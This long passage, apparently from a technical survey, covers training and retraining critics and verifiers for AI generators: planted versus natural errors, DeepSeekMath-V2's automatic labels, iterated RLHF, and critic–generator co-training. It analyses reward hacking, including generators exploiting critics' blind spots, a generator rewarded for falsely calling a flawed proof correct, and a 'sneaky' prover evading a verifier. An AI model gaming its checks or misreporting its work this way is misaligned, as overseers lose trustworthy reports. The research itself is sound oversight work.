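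A bug that looks realistic may still be easy to catch. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people experienced in Python correctly told real bugs from synthetic ones only 55% of the time, but they saw each bug next to its fix, so they didn't have to find it.

Some comparisons also exaggerate the gap between planted and natural errors. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the best code reviewer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85 on synthetic samples and 0.07 on real code changes. The real changes were about 20 times as large, and F1 also fell steeply with size, so the difference cannot come from planting alone.

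Another approach is to let the errors arise by accident. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) asked a coding agent to add features to existing software and kept the versions that broke a test. The mix of bug types was closer to that of real bugs than when the agent was told to plant bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41% of the accidental bugs and 55% of the deliberate ones. A repair agent trained on the accidental bugs scored about 2% higher than agents trained on other bug collections and used about half as much data.

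These results concern repairing bugs, not noticing them. The accidental bugs also came with changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for deliberate ones, so some of their extra difficulty comes from the size of the change. Still, the training result fits a study that *RXSynth* (2026) cites for its collection of Java bugs. In that study, synthetic examples chosen for their similarity to real bugs trained a better model than a larger, unfiltered set, so a planted bug can be genuine and still be a poor training example.

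### Where labels for missed errors can come from

Natural misses are thus worth the trouble of finding, but some source other than the critic has to identify them.

**Longer human search** can reveal errors of any kind, including ones that no test covers, but people also pass bad work. McAleese and colleagues had a second contractor review ChatGPT training answers that a first had rated "flawless", and the second rated 6% of them poorly. The figure was 24% for such answers when CriticGPT had reported a problem and the reviewer could read its critique. The two groups differ because CriticGPT selected the answers in the second, but both show that human approval doesn't prove an answer is correct.

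Reviewers who stop at the first error in a proof can miss the one that matters, because an early slip is often harmless and the fatal flaw comes later. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had mathematicians annotate whole proofs. To save the experts' time, the researchers first ran a verifier several times on each proof and kept the proofs that got mixed verdicts. This selection favours errors that the verifier sometimes catches. With eight verdicts per proof, two thirds of errors as hard as type C would pass all eight and never reach an expert.

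**Executed tests** reveal wrong behaviour however convincing the code looks, but only on the inputs they cover. They cannot reveal most security flaws, for example, or violations of a requirement they leave out. They can also fail correct code, which matters most when a team is looking for missed errors. Mahmud found that 6 of his 120 supposedly buggy designs were equivalent to the correct versions and had failed only because of simulation quirks. Those six made up half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss. A critic trained on such "misses" would learn to reject correct code, so a person should check a sample of cases where the tests and the critic disagree.

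Checking a final answer against a **reference answer** takes almost no effort and shows whether the answer is wrong. This can correct the critic's verdict, but it can't supply a critique because it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. It also misses errors in arguments that reach the right answer, and it doesn't help when the task is to write a proof.

**Disagreement between critics** can narrow the search for missed errors. Suppose a second critic catches half of the 104 errors that the first one passed in the worked example and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. Reviewers then have 546 outputs to examine instead of 9,980. About one in ten contains a missed error, so finding each one takes about nine hours instead of 80.

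When the two critics disagree, someone still has to decide which is right, even if the second is much stronger. On hard mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut the share of wrong answers that passed from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong, which implies that about a fifth of its rejections were mistaken.

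Agreement between critics cannot reveal an error they share. The case study *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that checked published counts from a satellite catalogue. The programs used different languages and data structures and agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong because both programs relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Critics that share a rubric or base model could also share errors.

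**Repeated verification** finds errors that the critic catches only occasionally. *VStress* (2026), which studies how to allocate a limited number of verifier calls, recommends another call only where it would add new information. Another call often adds little. When Mahmud sampled three models five times per design, 93% to 94% of designs received the same verdict all five times.

Kong and colleagues used a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if all eight verification passes accepted it. On 94 held-out proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs their verifier rejected from 77% to 85%. If the passes had erred independently, they would have rejected nearly all the invalid proofs, so the 15% they accepted mostly contained errors that the verifier missed consistently.

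### Automatic labels in DeepSeekMath-V2

The most developed attempt to obtain labels through repeated verification is a system for writing mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 contest problems and had a language model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with the reward

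reward = *F* × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)

Here *F* is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise, *s*′ is the verifier's score, and *s* is the expert's.

This reward gives full marks to a verifier that scores a flawed proof correctly, even if the flaws it lists don't exist. General-purpose models can also reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. On Kong and colleagues' set of 888 expert-labelled proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 71% of the invalid ones, but only 56% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis.

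To close the gap, Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Experts graded analyses to provide its training data. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. However, these quality scores came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained against.

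The proof generator trained against the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

reward = *F* × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is higher when the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and when its analysis is sound. If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, a generator that reports the flaw can earn 0.24, while one that claims the proof is correct earns nothing. But if the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof full marks, the generator can earn 1 by claiming the proof is correct and only 0.76 by correctly scoring it 0.

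As the generator improved, the verifier needed labels for harder proofs. At first, experts supplied them with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
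3. If at least *k* of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets the label 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the previous round's verifying and proof-writing abilities. Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds.

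The fourth step means that an error missed by every analysis turns a flawed proof into a training example of a correct one. The chance of this depends on how often a single analysis finds the error and the meta-verifier confirms it. The numbers of analyses here are illustrative:

| Chance of a confirmed catch per analysis | Labelled correct after 8 analyses | After 32 | After 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
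| 5% | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More computation therefore recovers most errors as hard as type C, which improves on labelling with single verdicts, but it doesn't help with errors that the verifier never catches. The false label can also make the verifier even less likely to catch errors it rarely finds. If it finds the fatal flaw during retraining and scores the proof 0, it gets no reward, because the label is 1. Retraining on these labels tends to make the verifier usually catch errors that it used to catch only sometimes, while reinforcing its tendency to miss the others.

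Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. But high overall agreement can hide a serious blind spot, just as high accuracy can. A more informative check would have experts look for errors only in the proofs labelled 1.

The finished system searched for proofs, running up to 64 verification attempts on each one. Experts credited it with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 attempts. This is good evidence that the verifier was reliable on contest problems, but it does not show how much the automatic labels contributed.

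### Planting errors that match the current generator

Natural misses are usually few, so a team will need to plant more errors like them. The best outputs to plant them in are recent ones from the current generator that the reference judge accepts. Old outputs, or outputs from another model, may differ in style and length, and the critic could learn to recognize those differences instead of the planted errors.

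The team then writes variations of the errors that tests or reviewers have confirmed the critic missed. Each variation should keep the logic of the mistake but change the task and the wording. In the median example, the function returns the upper of two middle values instead of their average. A variation could be a percentile function that returns the nearest value when the task calls for interpolation.

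Wu and colleagues' results suggest that where an error is placed matters as much as what the error is. One way to find a natural place is to cut off a correct program just before the critical step and have the current generator complete it many times. Any completion that fails the tests contains an error that the generator makes in that context. If none fail, a person can edit the step by hand to add an error. Prompting a language model to insert an error is less reliable. In early trials by Wu and colleagues, models often pointed out the mistake in their output or made an implausible one.

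A test or a person must confirm that each planted error makes the output wrong, since an edit can be harmless. If the example is meant to cover a blind spot, the current critic should also miss the error every time across several attempts.

The training set needs matching correct examples too. When Kong and colleagues added more difficult, mostly invalid proofs to their verifier's training data, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 72% to 80%, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66% to 57%. They then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. With these added, the verifier accepted 81% of valid proofs and still rejected 77% of invalid ones.

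Some repaired proofs may still be wrong even though they are labeled "correct". Kong and colleagues used strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 to confirm the repairs, but those models accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs on the group's own benchmark. When an error has been planted in a proof, the unedited original is a safer correct example to pair with it, provided that the reference judge has accepted the original.

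Old error types should stay in the critic's training set even after the generator has stopped making them. CriticGPT's critiques left out errors that were rare in its training data, and a critic that no longer detects an error type would stop training the generator to avoid it. Developers have to decide how to weigh old data against new at each retraining.

### Telling an aging critic from an easy test

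Teams that train a critic on planted errors usually hold some out for testing, but the critic's score on these can keep rising while it becomes less useful. Suppose its recall on held-out planted errors rises from 80% to 94% over three rounds of training, while its recall on fresh natural errors, measured with a reference judge, falls from 74% to 35%. The critic has become better at catching the kinds of errors people thought to plant, but the generator now makes other kinds.

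Two explanations fit these numbers, and each needs a different fix. The generator may be making kinds of error that are missing from the planted set, or the planted set may contain the right kinds in a form that is too easy to spot, as in the multiplication experiment by Wu and colleagues.

To test whether planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones, the team can plant copies of recent misses in other outputs and run the critic on both the copies and the originals. It has to rerun the originals because it chose them for having been missed, and a critic whose verdicts vary will catch some of them the second time. If the critic catches 70% of the copies and 10% of the originals, planting has made the errors easier to catch, and the team should train on more natural misses. If it catches about 10% of both, the copies are as hard to catch as the originals and can go into the training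 set.

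## Retraining the critic at intervals

Once a team has labels for errors its critic misses, it can retrain the critic and then train the generator against the new version. Researchers who work with human preferences call this loop iterated RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each round has four steps:

1. The current generator answers a set of prompts.
2. People, or some other source of verdicts besides the critic, label the answers.
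3. The team retrains the critic on the labels.
4. The generator trains against the retrained critic, and its new answers begin the next round.

The team makes three choices in every round. It can retrain the critic on only the newest labels, on all the labels so far, or on a fixed-size sample from every round. It can discard earlier critics or combine them with the new one. It can continue training the generator from its latest checkpoint or restart from the base model (here, the fine-tuned model before any training against a critic).

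### Early practice

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with first using this loop, in 2022. Their reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring answers, which they attributed to a lack of training data in that range. A single batch of labels on the base model's answers will usually have this gap, because the base model seldom writes answers that score very highly, whereas the trained generator writes many. Bai and colleagues restarted the generator from the base model in every round.

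Meta followed a similar routine for its Llama 2 chat models, collecting human comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive RLHF versions. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on outputs from the newest generator, so Meta gathered new comparisons with its latest chat models before each round of tuning. To check for over-optimization, the team also scored outputs with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. The team found no divergence between the two reward models and suspected that the regular updates were helping.

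### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested all three choices in a controlled experiment. Their generator, Pythia-410M, had 410 million parameters, and their main critics had 70 million. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as the measure of true quality.

In each round, the generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated labeller picked the better one. The researchers trained a new critic on these comparisons, always starting from the same checkpoint. They then trained the generator against the critic for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every 300 steps, they scored the generator's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the critic and the labeller. They ran each method for four rounds with eight random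 seeds, except for the method that used only the latest data and critic and restarted from the base model, which had four seeds.

In the first round, the labeller's score collapsed once the generator's KL divergence from the base model passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence with every way of combining data, provided the generator restarted from the base model. A divergence of 200 is extreme, since picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a divergence of only 10. These runs used a very weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, so a team that keeps its generator closer to the base model may never see this collapse.

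Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and the advantage was already visible in the second round. Much of it probably came from having more data, since by the fourth round the critic that kept everything had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Training on a constant-size sample from all rounds worked only slightly better than training on the latest data alone. The extra data may have mattered more here than it would for a team with a million comparisons, because 1,000 is below the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

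The gap between the critic's score and the labeller's narrowed every round when the researchers kept all the data and restarted the generator. The gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds with every method they tried. They also compared the full distributions of the two scores, because averages can hide large errors among the highest-scoring answers. Retraining extended the range over which the critic was reliable, but in every round the distributions moved apart again once the generator had gone far enough from the base model.

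These results may not hold for large models trained on human labels. A simulated labeller applies the same standard in every round, while people disagree and can change their standards over time. The critics could also learn the simulated labeller's mistakes, which the labeller's score can't reveal. When Wolf and colleagues used critics with 160 million parameters, some methods that had fallen well behind came close to the best one.

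### Forgetting old errors

Retraining a critic only on recent errors can make it worse at catching older ones. In the worked example, a batch of 10,000 outputs drawn after four filtering passes will probably contain no type A errors. If the team retrains the critic on that batch alone, the new critic catches 80% of type C errors, up from 5%, but only 40% of type A errors, down from 90%.

The team then restarts the generator from the base model, which still makes type A errors in 10% of its outputs. After one pass, type A errors survive in 6% of the original outputs, compared with 1% under the old critic.

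| Critic | Recall on recent errors | Recall on base-model errors | Wrong outputs after one pass from base | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 74% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Retrained on recent errors only | 73% | 45% | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| Retrained on old and recent errors | 73% | 79% | 3.6% | 0.3% |

The last row assumes that the critic keeps its 90% catch rate on type A while learning to catch type C. In this example, restarting with the critic trained only on recent errors produces a worse generator than the original critic did. A test on recent outputs would not reveal this, because both retrained critics catch 73% of the errors there. A team that plans to restart its generator should also test each new critic on the base model's errors.

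If the generator continues from its latest checkpoint instead, it makes almost no type A errors, so the critic's forgetting does little harm at first. The errors could return later, since the critic penalizes them less than half as often as before.

Forgetting also affects generators. Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on outputs sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the team added the best outputs from all earlier rounds, and *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem.

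The experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that a critic may forget less than in the worked example. After a restart, critics trained only on the latest comparisons still gave better results than the first-round critic. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives evidence of a larger effect in a toy problem. The generator produced points in a ten-dimensional space, with true quality highest at one point. The critic, a small neural network, learned from new samples after every 15 generator updates, for 4,000 rounds.

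When the critic trained on only the 50 most recent samples, the generator approached the best point and then drifted away. Keeping 500 samples, or the last 100 rounds, did not reliably prevent this. With the full history, the generator came close to the best point. This critic was too small to represent true quality well, and a larger one largely avoided the drift even with 50 samples. A large critic may therefore need less history.

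Reweighting old labels can adapt a critic to the current generator without new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weighting, a statistical method that in its basic form gives each old example the weight

weight = probability under the current generator / probability under the generator that wrote it

The paper reports that this reached a higher final reward without additional data, while standard training stagnated. But reweighting can't teach the critic about an error that is missing from the old labels, and it can give very large weights to errors that were rare in them. If type D errors grow from 0.01% to 72% of outputs, each labelled example of one gets an average weight of 7,200, so a single wrong label could dominate the critic's training.

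### Continuing or restarting the generator

Restarting from the base model was the most reliable choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. Generators that continued from their latest checkpoint over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Generators trained with the same data strategy but restarted each round kept improving.

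More accurate scores from the critic may not repair an over-optimized generator. In the type D example, training at 1/*b* = 10 raised these overrated errors from 0.01% to 72% of outputs. Suppose the retrained critic scores them the same as correct answers. If training continues from the over-optimized generator, with the KL penalty measured against it, type D errors stay at 72%, because KL-penalized training preserves the ratio between the probabilities of outputs with equal rewards.

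If the retrained critic instead flags 90% of type D errors, restoring the original ratio takes training at 1/*b* of about 11, slightly more pressure than it took to distort the ratio. Restarting from the base model brings type D back to 0.01% immediately.

In theory, the damage would also disappear if the KL penalty always used the base model as its reference, because the best possible generator would then depend only on the base model and the new critic. Many methods update the reference instead. In iterative direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, each round's generator typically becomes the reference for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this carries errors from noisy preferences into later rounds and can amplify them.

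Even with the right reference point, an over-optimized generator may no longer produce the answers it needs to learn from. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to falling entropy, meaning the generator's outputs had become less varied. If 99.9% of its answers to a prompt contain type D errors, a group of eight samples has less than a 1% chance of including one without them, so in most training steps the critic has no better answer to reward.

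A compromise is to start each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final generator:

startₖ = (1 − η) · startₖ₋₁ + η · finalₖ₋₁

The formula averages the models' parameters. Setting η to 0 restarts from the base model, and setting it to 1 continues from the latest checkpoint. Results with this method improved on average from round to round, but it could not correct the runs that had over-optimized badly. It worked better with the larger critics, and Wolf and colleagues suggest it might eventually perform as well as restarting.

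Restarting discards real improvements along with the errors. Over four rounds, the generator trains for 24,000 steps, but the final version has trained for only 6,000 of them. The other 18,000 serve only to produce answers for labelling. The extra training was practical in this study, where all four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each seed and method. A team with a large model may prefer to continue from a checkpoint saved before the reference judge's score began to fall, which keeps some of the gains and avoids most of the damage.

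### Combining earlier critics

Earlier critics still detect the errors they learned to catch, so combining them with the new one might protect against forgetting. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the critics' scores, using the lowest score, and averaging the critics' parameters into a single critic. With 70-million-parameter critics, averaging scores or parameters did not significantly improve on using the latest critic alone. With 160-million-parameter critics, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest gave results close to those from keeping all the data. Both methods require running every critic on every output, whereas averaging parameters adds no computation during generator training.

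The choice between the average and the lowest score matters most for overrated errors. Suppose the old critic scores type D errors one point above correct answers, and the new critic scores the two equally. Averaging the scores leaves type D a half-point bonus, so it still overtakes correct answers, but at 1/*b* of about 18 instead of 9. Using the lowest score removes the bonus if the critics agree on correct answers.

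With pass/fail verdicts, taking the lowest score means rejecting any output that either critic flags. If the original critic and the one retrained only on recent errors miss errors independently, together they catch 94% of type A errors and 81% of type C. But they also reject more correct outputs. If each critic independently flags 10% of correct outputs, the pair rejects 19%.

Gauthier and colleagues use the previous critic in another way. They look at how retraining changed an output's score:

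correction = new critic's score − previous critic's score

If an output's score drops when the critic is retrained, this suggests that the previous critic overrated it. The generator's reward adds the change in score, multiplied by a constant, to the new critic's score, so the output loses more reward than it would under the new critic alone. This is meant to steer the generator away from an overrated region before the critic has fully corrected its scores there.

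They tested a version of this for pairwise comparisons on a language model with one billion parameters. A separate model compared the corrected generator's answers with those of a generator trained without the correction. It rated the corrected generator's answer better 242 times and the other's better 201 times, with 374 ties. The advantage was larger, 440 to 256, when the correction used the simulated labeller's true preferences, which a team would not normally have for every candidate answer.

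### Four months of retraining at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel*, a report from Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), shows how much accuracy a critic can lose on new data. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model to increase user engagement, using reward models that predict which of two responses human annotators will prefer. The report gives results for four reward models, each trained on all the data up to a given date. The dates were 25 to 41 days apart.

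The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred response when annotators had judged existing conversations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
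| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch than on the latest batch it had trained on. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3% on October's, which is no better than guessing. Retraining restored the accuracy each time.

The reward models showed almost no forgetting. Accuracy on the September batch stayed between 71.5% and 74.2% as Meta added later data. Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility between batches to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. If the guidelines had changed, old labels could have contradicted new ones. Meta kept the old data in the training set for all four reward models, so the results don't show how much they would have forgotten without it.

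The table is less helpful for choosing an interval. The September reward model's accuracy dropped once and then stayed about the same, whereas if the model had aged gradually, its accuracy should have kept falling from October to December. The batches may have differed in their users, prompts and product features as well as in the generator's outputs, so a two-week-old critic might do as badly on a new batch as a six-week-old one.

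### A calendar or a trigger

Laboratories that publish their retraining intervals mostly set them by date or by the amount of data. Meta collected comparisons weekly for Llama 2 and, in late 2024, updated its character reward models about once a month. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) includes a method that retrained after every 25,600 simulated human choices, keeping all the data and restarting both the critic and the 9-billion-parameter generator.

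Asghari and colleagues say that shorter intervals improve results but soon require too much compute. If each critic trains from scratch on all the labels so far, dividing 200,000 comparisons into eight rounds means processing 900,000 comparisons in total. Sixteen rounds would require processing 1.7 million, and the generator would also have to restart twice as often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes retraining the whole reward model at each iteration as requiring too much compute, and updates only a small added component.

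Very frequent retraining can also fail. In Gauthier and colleagues' toy problem, the generator drifted despite almost constant retraining. They argue that by the time a critic corrects one overrated region, the generator may already have moved on to another. In that case, a larger critic or a longer history helps more than retraining more often.

Retraining on a fixed schedule makes it easy to book annotators and plan computing time. But in the earlier experiments with fixed critics, the critics became unreliable at very different speeds, so a monthly schedule could waste labels on a critic that still works or leave a failing one in place for weeks. Retraining based on measured recall adapts to the run, but the measurement is often noisy.

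Suppose the team in the worked example decides to retrain when recall falls below 50%. The critic's recall falls to 49% after one filtering pass. By then, 1,000 outputs contain about 44 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for recall extends about 15 percentage points either way. The team could retrain much too early or too late unless it labels more outputs or waits for two low readings in a row.

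Noisy human labels make the measurement harder still. Nie and colleagues compared an untrained reward model with one trained on pairs that three annotators had agreed on. Both scored 59.0% when tested against one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the untrained model scored 66.8% and the trained one 70.9%. A trigger based on single labels would have missed the improvement, and it could miss a decline in the same way.

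Recall alone also doesn't show whether the critic overrates an error, so a trigger should include a second condition. The team should stop and retrain if the critic's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score falls.

After its twelfth version failed, Meta found a warning sign that needs no new labels. On user conversations, the reward model rated that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two figures, as a sign of over-optimization. The 65% limit is based on a handful of versions and only one clear failure of this kind.

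No direct comparison settles whether retraining on a fixed schedule or in response to measurements makes better use of the same number of labels. Wolf and colleagues kept the interval at 6,000 steps throughout. A reasonable approach is to combine the two, labelling a small batch from the current generator on a fixed schedule and retraining the critic when the measurements show it is needed. Part of each batch should stay out of the critic's training data. Meta did this for Llama 2, reserving 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. The training labels should still come from a source other than the reference judge.

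The trigger also has to allow for labeling time. If recall is falling by 10 percentage points a week and a full batch takes two weeks to label, a team that wants a new critic by the time recall reaches 50% has to start labeling at 70%.

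## Training the critic and the generator together

A critic retrained at intervals goes out of date again as soon as the generator resumes training. Co-training shortens this delay by updating both models in the same run, so the critic learns from the generator's current errors. Frequent updates don't help a critic that learns from its own verdicts, so each design depends on what the critic is rewarded for and on the source of truth that neither model can change.

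The approach is older than language models. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them apart from real photographs, which serve as a fixed ground truth.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) set up a related game in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school math problems with known answers. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" generator earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" generator earned it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The sneaky generator thus supplied errors that the verifier had missed, already labeled as wrong. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful generator's work and less accurate on the sneaky generator's,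 so errors that had adapted to the small verifier were also harder for people to catch.

### An outside check on each objection

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, deal with tasks that have too many requirements to check one by one. An output counts as correct only if it meets all of them, so its score equals its score on whichever requirement it does worst on. The critic's job is to find that requirement:

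max over generators, min over critics: E[*R*(prompt, output, *c*)]

Here *c* is the requirement the critic names. An external validator sets *R* to 1 if the output meets *c* and to 0 if not. The generator's reward is *R* and the critic's is 1 − *R*, so the critic gets nothing for an unfounded objection.

For biographies, the critic picks one claim that it predicts is false. The validator first confirms that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites, so that the critic can't invent a false claim and flag it, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the critic writes a test input but no expected output. In the median example, it might propose the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A reference solution returns 2.5 and the program with the even-length bug returns 3, so the critic receives its reward because the outputs differ.

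Both models learn through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Each of the generator's pairs contains an output that survived the critic's objection and one that didn't. Each of the critic's pairs contains an objection the validator upheld and one it rejected.

Training raised the share of correct claims in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many validator calls. The share fell to 64.1% at the start of training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a critic that had not yet learned to find even obvious mistakes.

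They also compared the trained critic with a fixed one, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of the critic's objections that the validator upheld late in training.

| Critic | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share of claims correct | Objections upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% | |
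| Fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% | 19% |
| Trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% | 40% |

By the study's main measure, the fixed critic did about as well as the trained one. The difference of 0.8 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 points across random seeds in a related experiment. With the fixed critic, the generator made fewer claims, both correct and false, while with the trained critic it made fewer false claims and more correct ones. A team that cares only about false claims might prefer the fixed critic.

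The trained critic's advantage is clearer in the last column. Under the fixed critic, about 17.5% of the generator's claims were wrong, so a critic that objected to claims at random would have been right about that often. The fixed critic was right 19% of the time, hardly better than chance. The trained critic was right about twice as often as chance. The comparison is rough because the claim counts come from test topics and the objections come from training.

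On code, the fixed critic's tests exposed a real error 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% later, while the trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. Wu and colleagues report that the fixed critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the generator solved 150 (91.5%) at first, 151 (92.1%) with the fixed critic and 153 (93.3%) with the trained one, a final difference of two problems between the critics.

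The validator sets the limit on what this game can teach. For each type of error, the catch rate has two factors:

catch rate = chance that the critic names the error × chance that the validator confirms it

Training the critic raises the rate at which it names errors, but not the rate at which the validator confirms them. If the critic names an error 90% of the time and the validator confirms it only 5% of the time, the catch rate is 4.5%. That rate will probably fall further, because the critic is rarely rewarded for such objections and training steers it towards others. The validator then limits what gets caught, as the fixed critic did before, and the errors that survive are the ones it can't confirm. When random labels replaced the validator's verdicts, the share of correct claims ended at 60.7%, slightly below where it had started.

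The code validator can miss a bug that the reference solution shares with the generator's program. This could have happened in some of the runs, where the same model wrote the reference solutions and served as the generator. Repeating the experiment with references from GPT-4o gave almost the same average score over nine benchmark results, 56.5 instead of 56.6, which suggests that shared bugs had little effect in that experiment. The validator can also accept a bad objection. If the reference returns 0 for an empty list and the generator's program raises an exception, the program fails, even if the task doesn't specify how to handle an empty list.

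### Rewards for advice that works

A critic's reward can also depend on the generator's next attempt. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train agents to shop on a simulated website (WebShop), carry out household tasks (ALFWorld), run science experiments (SciWorld) and answer questions by searching documents (DeepSearch). In their method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and is scored under the environment's official rules. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight separate pieces of advice. The agent tries again with each one.

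Both models then receive a GRPO update on the same batch. The agent's reward is the score of the new attempt, and the critic's is

gain = ln((1 − old score + 0.1) / (1 − new score + 0.1))

The logarithm rewards progress more when the score is already near perfect. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. GRPO partly cancels this effect because it compares only the eight pieces of advice on the same attempt, so the old score is the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison. The logarithm still widens the gap between good and nearly perfect second attempts.

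To test whether the critic needs updating, Li and colleagues froze it and left everything else the same. The table gives final scores.

| Model and critic | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, co-trained critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
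| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, co-trained critic | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

The co-trained critic gave the best result in every column. On SciWorld, the frozen critic did about 10 points worse than no critic with either model. Li and colleagues conjecture that the agent relies too heavily on outdated advice in complex environments, but they did not test this.

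On WebShop, the run with the frozen critic did well early in training, then slowed, and the co-trained run overtook it. This looks like aging, where a fixed critic becomes outdated as the agent changes. It can't be evasion, because the agent's reward came only from the environment. The critic only gave feedback, so training did not select for errors it misses.

Even the evidence for aging is incomplete. The experiment seems to freeze the critic at the start, when it is still a copy of the base model. That model, Qwen3-4B, scores only 0.3 on ALFWorld and 4.5 on SciWorld without further training, so the frozen critic would never have learned the tasks it was advising on. Its advice could have stayed just as useful as it was at first while the other critic improved. Freezing a critic halfway through a co-training run would distinguish between the two explanations.

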